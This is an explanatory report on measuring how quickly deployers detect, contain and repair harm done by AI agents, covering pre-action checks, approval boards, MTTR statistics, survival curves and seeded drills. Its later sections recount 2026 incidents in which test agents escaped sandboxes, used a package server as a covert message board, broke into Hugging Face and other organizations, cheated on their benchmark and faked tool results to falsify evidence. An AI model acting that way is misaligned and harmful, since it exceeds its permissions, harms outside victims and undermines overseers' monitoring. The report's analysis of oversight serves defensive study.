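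Over 1,000 calls on a local system, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds. The model itself usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay would not be noticeable.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The perfect score may overstate how well it would block real attacks, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the test attacks themselves from known techniques, and the system looks for known patterns. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a system that misses 1 in 20 would have about a 9% chance of blocking them all. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only six false alarms. All six were legitimate database searches for records that met one condition *or* another, a form that attackers also use, so a deployer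 whose agent runs many such searches would see more false alarms.

A more serious problem is harm that looks like normal work. A pattern check would have let all 1,000 of the shop's wrong addresses through, because nothing in the text of the call shows that the customer lives somewhere else. To catch these errors, the shop would need to compare each new address with its source. Such a check is harder to build and specific to the task.

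Checks can also fail because they rely on what an agent is supposed to do. Obsidian describes an agent labeled "reporting" that uses an administrator's account. The agent is supposed to only read data, but the account can delete tables, and an ordinary request like "clean up the old staging tables" could lead the agent to do so. The check therefore has to look at the permissions the agent will actually use. Obsidian also recommends that a refusal give the agent a clear reason and tell it not to retry. An agent that receives only a raw error may look for another way to do the same damage.

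The shop's agent makes 20 changes a minute, so an eight-millisecond check on each would delay it by only about 10 seconds an hour. False alarms would delay it more. At a rate of 1.2%, the system would wrongly stop about 14 calls an hour, and if each waited a minute for a person, the agent would spend 14 minutes of every hour paused. AEGIS pauses the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a decision, so if nobody answered, the agent would wait 72 minutes for each hour's worth of work.

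### Human approval and the record of approval boards

Many companies have years of experience with human approval through change advisory boards, committees that review changes other teams want to make to live systems. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied these boards at financial firms, in a review discussed by Kosli, which sells software for managing changes. Failed changes were the most common cause of the incidents that firms reported to the regulator. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had not rejected any in 2019, according to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

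A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 95% of proposals are sound, a perfect board would approve 95%, and teams may prepare more carefully when they know that someone will look. The board also needs to stop the bad proposals, and the evidence that boards do this is poor. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team made delivery worse, and that DORA found no evidence of a lower failure rate. The result goes back to *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to get changes to users and restored service more slowly.

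The finding on failure rates is open to doubt because companies sometimes set up a board after a run of failed releases, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* mentions. If unreliable companies are more likely to have boards, a board that reduced failures could appear to make no difference, because it would only bring an unreliable company's failure rate down to the average. The surveys can't rule this out.

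Separate research suggests a narrower criticism, that the problem is reviewing every change rather than having reviews at all. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with better availability or fewer failures. It also found a strong correlation between "effective" change management and availability. I put less weight on this second result because people may be quicker to call their process effective when their systems stay up.

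The finding about slow delivery doesn't apply to a check that takes eight milliseconds. A board that meets every two weeks encourages teams to save up their changes and release them together, which makes faults harder to find. A check on each tool call doesn't create such a queue. An automatic rule is also applied to the exact command that is about to run, while a board usually sees a description written by the team that wants approval.

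The finding about failure rates is still a useful warning that a control can exist for years without anyone knowing whether it prevents harm. A deployer can test its check much more easily than a bank can test its board, by running seeded drills and counting how many the check stops.

Human approval of agent actions is more like the boards. When a person receives hundreds of requests a day and nearly all of them are fine, it becomes easy to approve them without reading. Obsidian recommends sending each request to a named person instead of a shared inbox, and refusing the action if nobody responds in time. It also recommends that each request show which permissions the agent would use, so the approver doesn't have to guess. These precautions are sensible, but the number of requests probably matters more.

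### A break-even example

DORA's 2026 report includes a cost model that puts prevention and repair on the same scale. Its sample company makes 50 deployments a year, of which 5% fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix and costs $100,000 an hour, so failures cost $1 million a year. After adopting AI, the company makes 56 deployments a year and 6% fail, which raises the annual cost by $344,000. InfoQ (2026) cites this increase as the report's example of an "instability tax". The model's inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

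The company could get back to $1 million by cutting its recovery time from four hours to just under three, or by lowering its failure rate from 6% to about 4.5%. Improving one reduces the value of improving the other, because preventing a failure saves $400,000 when repairs take four hours but only $100,000 when they take one.

For an agent, a check before each action is worth having if

probability of harm × share of harm caught × loss prevented > cost of delay + cost of wrongly stopped work

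Suppose that one in a million of the shop agent's calls would delete the customer database, which would happen about once in five weeks of continuous running. Each deletion would cost $200,000, and a check would catch 80% of them, so checking a call would save 16 cents on average. An automatic check with AEGIS's false-positive rate would wrongly stop 1.2% of calls. If each of those cost $5 in staff time and lost work, the average cost would be 6 cents per call, and the delay would add almost nothing. The automatic check would therefore be worth having. Paying a person 50 cents to review each call would not be worthwhile, because even catching every deletion would save only 20 cents per call.

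The result depends heavily on how well the shop can repair the damage. If a tested backup reduced the loss to $2,000, even the automatic check would cost more than it saved.

| Type of check | Cost per call | Worthwhile if harm is more likely than: loss of $200,000 | Worthwhile if harm is more likely than: loss of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | $0.06 | 1 in 2.7 million calls | 1 in 27,000 calls |
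| Human approval of every call | $0.50 | 1 in 320,000 calls | 1 in 3,200 calls |

Human approval becomes worth far more than it costs once the shop sorts its calls and sends only the risky ones to a reviewer. Suppose that only one call in a thousand deletes anything or changes records in bulk, and that all the dangerous calls are among these. Each of these calls then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the database, and a 50-cent review saves $160 on average. The agent makes 1,200 calls an hour, so the reviewer would get about one request an hour and might actually read it.

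This calculation leaves out some costs. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and having a second AI model judge each call would cost more than simple pattern matching. Averages also understate the danger of a loss that the business couldn't survive. A shop that would close if it lost its customer database should pay for more protection than this calculation would justify.

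The probability of harm is the hardest number to find, since a deployer may never have seen the event it fears, but an exact figure isn't necessary. For a $200,000 loss, the shop only has to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 2.7 million calls, and few deployers could justify saying it was below.

### What release data cannot show about agents

Staged release is bad at catching rare disasters. If the shop gave 5% of the agent's calls to a new version, that version would make 60 calls an hour. A deletion that happens once in a million calls would take nearly two years, on average, to appear in the trial. Comparison with a control group works well for frequent faults, such as a rise in complaints, but a check before execution can stop a rare fault the first time it occurs.

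DORA's measures also depend on deployments being similar to one another, but an agent's actions range from reading a web page to paying an invoice. An agent that makes 999 searches and one wrong payment has a failure rate of 0.1%, and could halve it by making another thousand searches. An agent's failure rate is therefore meaningful only if the deployer calculates it separately for each type of action.

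Few respondents to DORA's 2025 survey used agents much, and 61% said they never used AI tools that work in the background and make changes without direct oversight. The survey's results on AI are therefore mainly about people who write software with an assistant and release it through the usual tests. Agents have become more common since then, and an agent that changes a live database may skip those tests.

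The survey also defines a failure as a change that degrades the service, and asks how long the service takes to restore. Like a limit on downtime, this measure misses errors that leave the service running, such as the shop's wrong addresses. If the agent had crashed the website and sent 500 customers the wrong invoice, the recovery time would end when the website came back, even if the customers still had the wrong invoices.

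## The view that average times mislead

Suppose the shop has had ten incidents with its agents, with times to detection of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 24 and 200 hours. The mean is 24.4 hours, even though staff noticed nine of the ten within a day. The median is 2.5 hours. If someone leaves out the longest case as an outlier, the mean drops to 4.9 hours. The shop could truthfully report any of these three figures.

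Incident times are often spread out like this, with many short cases and a few very long ones, which also partly explains why IBM's average for breaches is so much longer than Mandiant's. Some engineers who run large online services have argued for years that organizations should stop averaging such times. Their evidence comes from outages and mostly concerns recovery times, but the uneven spread causes the statistical problem, so it applies to detection times as well.

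### Why the longest cases matter most

Some critics of MTTR tend to favor leaving out extreme cases, which makes an average steadier. *MTTR is dead, long live CIRT*, which proposes a replacement, objects that the usual average includes incidents that staff put aside for months or ignored completely. When an AI agent causes the incidents, those are the ones a deployer most needs to count.

An engineer at Amazon Web Services makes the opposite case. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, points out that an operator counts each outage once, while customers run into it in proportion to its length. If they arrive at a steady rate, a ten-hour outage catches 20 times as many of them as a half-hour one. For a customer who arrives during an outage, the average remaining wait is

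mean of the squared durations ÷ (2 × mean duration)

For the shop's ten detection times, this comes to 83 hours, more than three times the mean and 33 times the median. If the shop's agents do harm at a steady rate, the average wrong record goes unrecognized for that long.

In Brooker's example, half of all outages last 30 minutes or less and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The mean outage lasts just over an hour, but Brooker puts the average for customers at about six hours. That is actually the full length of the outage that the average affected customer encounters. The formula counts only the time left after the customer arrives, and it gives about three hours. By either measure, the operator's average greatly understates what customers experience.

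The median is even less useful for this purpose, because it would be the same if the shop's longest incident had lasted 2,000 hours instead of 200. The mean is worth knowing because multiplying it by the number of incidents gives the total, here 244 hours of unrecognized harm, 82% of it from the longest incident. Critics mainly object that few organizations have enough incidents to measure the mean accurately.

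### Davidovič's simulation

The best-known test is by a Google engineer. Štěpán Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), asked whether a company that really had shortened its incidents would be able to see this in its mean time to recovery. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The simulation works roughly like this:

1. Take the durations of a company's real incidents.
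2. Draw two groups of incidents from them at random.
3. Shorten every incident in the second group by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that always works.
4. Subtract the second group's mean from the first group's. A positive result is a visible improvement.
5. Repeat this many times.

FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for three companies, and Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), give the number of incidents those results are based on.

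| Company | Incidents in the data | Of these, in 2019 | Runs in which the average got worse | Runs with a visible gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 609 | 20% | 64% |

The tool worked in every run, but at company A the average time got worse in more than a third of runs. Company C had the most incidents and the clearest results, as expected, because random differences shrink as groups get larger.

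Davidovič also ran the simulation without shortening anything, and many runs still produced a much shorter or much longer average. With no tool, each group is equally likely to have the lower mean, so half of the runs should show some improvement. Chance also raises the difference as often as it lowers it, so an illusory gain as large as the real one should appear about as often as chance erased the real one. From the table, a rough estimate is 38%, 40% and 20% of the time.

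A fall in the average is very weak evidence that a tool works. At company A, a manager would see the average fall by 10% or more about half the time if the tool worked, and 38% of the time if it did nothing.

### The VOID reports

Courtney Nash, who started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), repeated the experiment on more companies. The VOID collects public reports of software failures, from social media posts to full investigations. It grew from 1,856 reports in March 2022 to almost 10,000 later that year, but the number of organizations rose only from 610 to 613, so most of the new reports must have come from companies already in it. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and found that the mean time to resolve rose in a third of cases, even though the simulation had shortened the incidents.

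Nash calls durations "grey data" because somebody has to decide when an incident started and ended, and companies do this differently. A 116-hour incident that consisted of updating some logs made one quarterly average at the video company Wistia look terrible. MTTR began in manufacturing, where the same parts wear out in the same ways and repair times are fairly predictable. Software failures have much less in common. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash likens averaging them to averaging the sizes of fruit and cars.

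The VOID data also showed no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company rated it, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. This is a good reason not to rank incidents by length, but delay can still do harm. Companies probably put more people on severe incidents and so finish them sooner, which would hide a connection. And once an agent starts writing wrong addresses, every extra minute adds more of them.

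Many organizations have not been persuaded that average times mislead. A keynote speaker at SREcon Americas 2026 brought back MTTR, which dismayed two podcast hosts interviewed in Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026). Byrum said the metric had returned even though Davidovič had discredited it.

### False trends and unpredictable processes

Averages are especially misleading when a manager reads them as a trend. In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein invented incident times with a true mean of 15 minutes and averaged them by month, with 25 incidents in each. The average was below 5 minutes in the first two months and about 12 in the third. It then improved until month 8, stayed low, and rose sharply in month 12. Anyone looking at the chart would want to know what went wrong in December, even though the true mean had stayed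 the same all year.

The distribution Hochstein chose is close to a worst case. It has so many extreme values that a slightly heavier tail would make its mean infinite. He believes real incidents follow a similar pattern, but says the post offers no evidence for this.

A year later he looked at real data, 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare had listed on its status page in 2025. Most were brief. The longest, a minor problem, took about 18 days, and the longest critical incident lasted 7 hours 40 minutes. He had excluded all billing problems, including the four longest incidents on the company's history page, one of which lasted 223 days. Adding one incident of that length to the 591 would raise the mean by about nine hours, so the mean depends heavily on which incidents the analyst excludes.

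In manufacturing, engineers say a process is "under statistical control" if its variation stays within limits calculated from its own record. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) applies this test to Cloudflare's incidents, several of which were far above the upper limit. In Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024), Hochstein quotes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's view that averages don't help improve a process that isn't under control, and concludes that MTTR will always be useless.

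Points above a control chart's limit show that long incidents are more common than a bell curve would predict, but they don't show that nobody can estimate how common they are. A common limit is three standard deviations above the mean, and a skewed process will cross it regularly without changing. With the spread in Brooker's example, about 1.5% of incidents would cross it, or 9 in 591. Hochstein's own invented data came from a process that never changed, and a control chart would probably have flagged that too.

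### When an average is still usable

The critics accept some of this. Nash concedes that at one company with thousands of incidents the average came much closer to the truth, though it was still sometimes wrong. CSO, a security magazine, reported the VOID's finding as holding "regardless of sample size", which is hard to reconcile with that concession. If incident times are as spread out as in Brooker's example, a company would need about 3,100 incidents before a change and 3,100 after it for a 10% improvement to stand out from chance by two standard errors. Using medians, it would need about 1,900 in each period, still more than most organizations have.

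A 10% improvement is also small. If company A had halved the length of its incidents, its average would have fallen in roughly 19 out of 20 runs, judging by the noise in Davidovič's results. A deployer that replaces a weekly review of its agent's logs with a live monitor may cut detection times by far more than half, and an average could well show the drop.

A deployer with many agents could collect thousands of small errors in a month, but many of them may share a cause. If one bad instruction causes 500 errors and staff notice them all at once, they are closer to one incident than to 500. Counting them separately would make the average look much more reliable than it is.

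Davidovič also sees a use for measurement. According to O'Reilly's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, the study offers better measures "for some contexts". DEV Community quotes its advice that a team improving one step should measure that step alone, because the other steps only add noise. If the shop buys a faster monitor, it should therefore compare the times from onset to first alert. The time until an employee opens the alert doesn't depend on the monitor and could easily obscure the difference.

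The critics have more trouble saying what should replace the average. The VOID report recommends service level objectives, which are targets for how well a service works for its users, but acknowledges that these also measure only past performance. It also suggests studying near misses. Nash said in 2022 that comparing near misses with actual incidents would give teams a numerator and a denominator, but in the later talk asked the audience not to do that, since nobody can count all their near misses. Nash's other measures, such as how many people and teams worked on an incident, describe the effort of responding. They may be more useful for learning from an incident, but a customer can't use them to find out how long an agent had been giving out wrong information.

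### Incidents that are still running

All the averages so far use only finished incidents. This makes detection look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished when someone calculates the average.

In a seeded drill, an incident can be listed before anyone has detected it, because the tester knows about it from the start. Its time to detection is then still unknown. Outside such drills, an incident that nobody has recognized can't be on anyone's list. Time to rollback is also unknown whenever repairs are still under way.

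Suppose a tester plants six drills at different times and checks the results on Friday afternoon. Staff have noticed three of them, after 1, 3 and 8 hours. The other three have gone unnoticed for 2, 12 and 20 hours so far. Statisticians call these three censored, meaning that their true detection times are known only to be longer than the times observed. The median for the three noticed drills is 3 hours, which is too optimistic as an estimate for all six. Treating the other three as if staff had noticed them on Friday would also be wrong.

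The standard solution is a survival curve, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described in 1958. It estimates what share of incidents remain unnoticed after a given time. To calculate it, the tester goes through the drills' detection times from shortest to longest. At each one, the tester takes the drills that had lasted at least that long and multiplies the previous share by the fraction of them that stayed unnoticed.

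| Hours after onset | Drills still unnoticed and under observation just before | Noticed | Estimated share still unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |

The drill that had run for only 2 hours counts in the first row and then drops out, because nobody knows whether staff would have noticed it by hour 3. The estimated share of drills still undetected falls below half at 8 hours, so the median time to detection is 8 hours instead of 3. The mean can't be calculated, because the curve stops with 42% still undetected and their detection times are unknown.

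Six drills give only a very rough curve. The method also assumes that the unfinished drills are no harder to notice than the others were at the same age. If the tester tends to call off drills that are going badly, the curve will be too optimistic.

### Incidents that nobody ever found

Some harmful actions are never recorded. A survival curve can't include them, because plotting one requires knowing that each incident happened and when it began. Choosing a different average doesn't fix this either, because an organization that detects every incident could record the same ten detection times as one that misses nine incidents out of ten.

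Suppose the shop now searches its old logs and finds two more incidents, each of which had been running for 90 days. The mean rises from 24.4 hours to 380, and the median from 2.5 hours to 4. The share of incidents that staff noticed within an hour drops from 40% to 33%. All three figures get worse, although the shop has just stopped two harmful processes that would otherwise have continued. A manager whose bonus depends on the average therefore has a reason not to search. Anthropic carried out a real search of this kind in 2026, looking for past break-ins by its own models.

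The shop can remove part of this paradox by assigning each incident to the month it began. The two discoveries then correctly make an earlier month look worse, and the current month's figure stays the same. But recent months will always look too good. An incident that began last week is in the records only if someone noticed it within a week, so the slow cases from that week are still missing. The shop would have to revise its old figures for as long as it keeps finding old incidents.

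### Percentiles and fixed limits

A common reply to the critics is to keep measuring times but stop averaging them. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* reports that engineers at Microsoft's Azure cloud service used percentiles when data were sparse or had major outliers, then examined the outliers separately. For the shop, the 90th percentile is 24 hours, meaning staff noticed nine out of ten incidents within that time.

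GitLab's *Incident Metrics* shows how a company can combine several such figures. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, aims to keep what it calls MTTR under 30 minutes, though it uses the median over the last 30 days. It also aims to stop the effects of more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes, and to detect more than 80% of them itself. It separately counts incidents that took over an hour and wants that number to fall towards zero. This count matters because a 31-minute incident and a month-long one would affect the median and the 30-minute share in the same way.

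GitLab includes only resolved incidents, so the hardest current incident doesn't count until it is over. If nobody recorded when the effects on customers began, GitLab measures from when someone declared the incident, which leaves out the whole time to detection. The start of these effects probably goes unrecorded most often in the incidents that took longest to notice.

Unfinished cases are easier to include in the share of cases noticed within a fixed limit than in an average time. A drill that has gone unnoticed for five hours has already failed a one-hour limit, so the shop can count it straight away. The shop can also base the limit on when the harm happens. If misdirected parcels leave the warehouse at 17:00, it can measure how many address errors staff notice before then.

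Both measures are still imprecise when there are few incidents. With ten incidents, the shop can be about 95% confident only that its long-run median is between 0.2 and 24 hours. Its 40% share within an hour is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 12% to 74%. Nash makes the same point about the median, which is less affected by long cases than the mean but still can't reliably show whether a team has improved.

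### How much a seeded drill can prove

Of these replies, only drills account for incidents nobody finds, because a drill that goes undetected is still counted. Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, argue that mean times are a poor measure for attacks that can succeed within minutes or even seconds, and propose measuring the share of an attacker's AI-related actions that a company detects. They rate 80% or more as good but acknowledge that no benchmark exists for this threshold. In a real attack, the company would know only the actions it had found, so the share is much easier to calculate in a drill.

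Staff can catch every harmful action in a small set of drills and still have a substantial miss rate. Suppose they catch 20 out of 20. If their true miss rate were 14%, they would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). The result therefore rules out miss rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

| Drill result | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
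|---|---|
| 5 caught out of 5 | 45% |
| 19 caught out of 20 | 22% |
| 20 caught out of 20 | 14% |
| 59 caught out of 59 | 5% |
| 299 caught out of 299 | 1% |

Improvement is also hard to prove. If staff catch 17 out of 20 in spring and 20 out of 20 in autumn, the shop's monitoring may not have improved. If nothing had changed and the three misses had fallen at random between the two rounds, all three would have landed in spring about 12% of the time.

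These calculations assume that the drills are independent and resemble the real thing. Twenty wrong addresses planted on the same morning amount to one test of whether anyone was checking addresses then. If the shop instead plants five examples of each of four kinds of harm and catches them all, its overall result is stronger, but it still can't rule out missing 45% of any one kind. Staff who know that a drill is under way will look harder than usual. A team could also catch every drill by treating everything as suspicious, so the shop has to count false alarms over the same period.

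Even so, a deployer can run more drills whenever it likes, but it can't get more data on real incidents unless more of them happen. It could run 299 drills on a fully automated check in an afternoon. Drills that test whether employees notice take longer, and at one a week, reaching 59 would take more than a year.

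## How long real agent incidents went unnoticed and unrepaired

Real incidents, unlike drills, rarely have exact published times. The fullest record is of a July 2026 attack in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published timelines, partly to the minute, that show when each noticed the attack. All times below are in UTC.

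The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and shared what they found through an internal server meant only to supply them with software packages. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

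### An alert that did not stop the run

The first signs came well before the July attack. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the package server, and agents also used strangers' leaked credentials to write files to Hugging Face. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed some internet access that the rules forbade. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it. It has found no evidence that the May activity at Hugging Face was connected to the July attack.

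A more serious compromise began at 20:15 on 26 June, when agents obtained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

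The agents kept their access for eight more days. On 29 June they began running their own code on the server. Late on 4 July they overloaded the server, which went down and set off another alert. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorized user and other signs of an intruder with administrator rights, and at 19:50 on 5 July they opened a security incident. Later that day OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

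The time to detection depends on whether the first investigation, on 27 June, counts as recognition. If it does, detection took at most 28 hours and containment took about eight days. If recognition came on 5 July, detection took just under nine days and containment took a few hours. The later date fits this report's definition better, because on 27 June the staff understood much of what was happening but decided that it could continue. A company that publishes only one of the two intervals could choose the recognition date that makes it look better.

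OpenAI's security tool had already found the agents, but people looked again because an overloaded server went down. Agents that put less strain on the server might have kept their access for longer.

OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached a public website by another route, so the containment had lasted about as long as the pause in testing. By 16:01 the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's responders had identified the earlier message board on 27 June, but the company says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it, or how much it mattered, when the first repairs were made.

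*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Two weeks passed between the June alert and the first leak at Hugging Face, so the advice not to stop looks like the decisive mistake.

OpenAI's decision to restart deserves at least as much attention as its decision not to stop on 27 June. When it did stop, on 5 July, it repaired what it had found and started again, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. If it had stopped on 27 June, made the same repairs and restarted, the break-in might only have come a week earlier. An earlier stop would have helped if it had led to a more thorough investigation.

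### Hugging Face noticed first

One of Hugging Face's production servers first returned internal data to an agent at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. This is the clearest start of the harm to Hugging Face, although agents had found 14 of its users' credentials the day before. The table combines OpenAI's event log with details from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

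| Time after the first leak | What the agents had done |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Shared Hugging Face's own credentials with other agents |
| 11 hours 29 minutes | Run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 18 hours 5 minutes | Gained administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 36 hours 50 minutes | Copied a private 731 MB dataset into OpenAI's test environment |
| 44 hours 12 minutes | Downloaded private source code |
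| 57 hours 36 minutes | Taken their last recorded action |

The last action came after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, so the team contained the attack within about two and a half days of the first leak. Containing it in half the time would have saved the source code and probably the dataset. To keep the first credentials from spreading, the team would have had to act within 26 minutes. Mandiant's ransomware cases followed the same pattern.

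The first public statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on Thursday 16 July and said that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that week began on Monday, the company detected it between 43 and 58 hours after the first leak.

There were warning signs before then, but two summaries of the company's timeline disagree about whether they were combined. According to noze, nobody combined the signals from several security tools during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the company's AI tools did combine them, but failed to raise the alert's priority and page the on-call team. Hugging Face's first statement fits Hatagale's account better. It says the company found the compromise by correlating signals, and it lists as one of the fixes that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes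 on any day of the week. If Hatagale's account is right, the first alert came before anyone recognized the attack, and part of the delay was the time an alert spent waiting for a person.

Repair took longer than containment. By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. But it was only beginning a wider replacement of its secrets, and it didn't yet know whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to the extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dated 27 July, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. It took two weeks from the day the attack ended to establish this.

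The gap arose partly because the agents had encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Replacing only those would have left the rest usable. Another reason is that the agents' leftovers were hard to tell from real threats, because scattered test code looked just like software that intruders use to hide. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, reports in an article for the security-training institute SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

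Agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face restored the servers, but it can't make that code secret again. It could only replace the stolen credentials so that they no longer worked.

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack about a week after Hugging Face had ended it. On 17 July, after seeing the public statement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The two companies then compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

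OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, detected it about nine days after the first leak. Hugging Face, the victim, detected it after two or three. Measured from OpenAI's detection, the time to containment was roughly minus seven days, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. When an agent harms an outsider, these intervals mean little unless the deployer states whose detection they are based on.

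### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 08:46 on 13 July, agents regained administrator access to the rebuilt package server. Nothing alerted OpenAI to this for six days. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with the server. This alert led OpenAI to the attack, although it was about something else. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

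Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in the five and a half hours between the two. At 14:43, agents using stolen credentials read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service. At 15:59 they took control of a machine outside their container, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

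After the alert, only a faster response could have stopped the agents from reading the secrets, though a faster monitor could have shortened the six days. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause such activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets, if someone had answered the alert immediately and the shutdown had worked.

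Containment had no single end point either. Responders began stopping the runs on 19 July and had blocked all new ones by the next day. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the experimental model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too. The time from alert to containment ranges from five and a half hours to ten days, depending on which step counts as containment. The later measures were partly precautions, since OpenAI doesn't report that the last version was doing any harm.

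OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. It began rebuilding the compromised servers and databases but gives no date for finishing and checking the work, so its time to rollback can't be calculated.

These times all come from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an outside investigation by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed when its staff saw each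 alert or what they decided.

According to the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 were posting within a few hours of the first message, and it took them less than four hours to develop a method of cheating that worked on any task in the test. On 19 July, OpenAI took longer than that to go from an alert to a shutdown.

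The agents also tried to falsify the evidence by faking tool results, which appeared in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes that the investigators saw were obvious tests, and they found no case in which an agent had altered the original records. OpenAI likewise says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors read. More capable forgery would make it much harder to establish when an incident began.

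### Anthropic's search of old test runs

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

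The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on 27 July, and the two that it could reach had not detected the activity.

Once someone looked, it took about a day to recognize the incidents. The delay came from the months in which nobody had looked for this kind of failure. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert while the agent was still working. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of all the runs would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

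Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its search, when it had found only transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. OpenAI's staff advised the opposite on 27 June. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because it had already read about the Hugging Face attack and knew what such a sign could mean. Stopping the tests could only prevent new incidents, since the runs that had caused the harm were long over. No one at Anthropic had ended those runs because of the harm.

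In one of the three incidents, another party responded much faster. A model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security systems, which had the authority to remove packages, detected it and took it down. Anthropic first reported that the package was online for "roughly one hour", and stated in a later assessment that PyPI removed it within an hour.

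PyPI contained the package within an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the agent then used to get into the company's database. Removing the package did not stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic learned of the incident only from its search in July.

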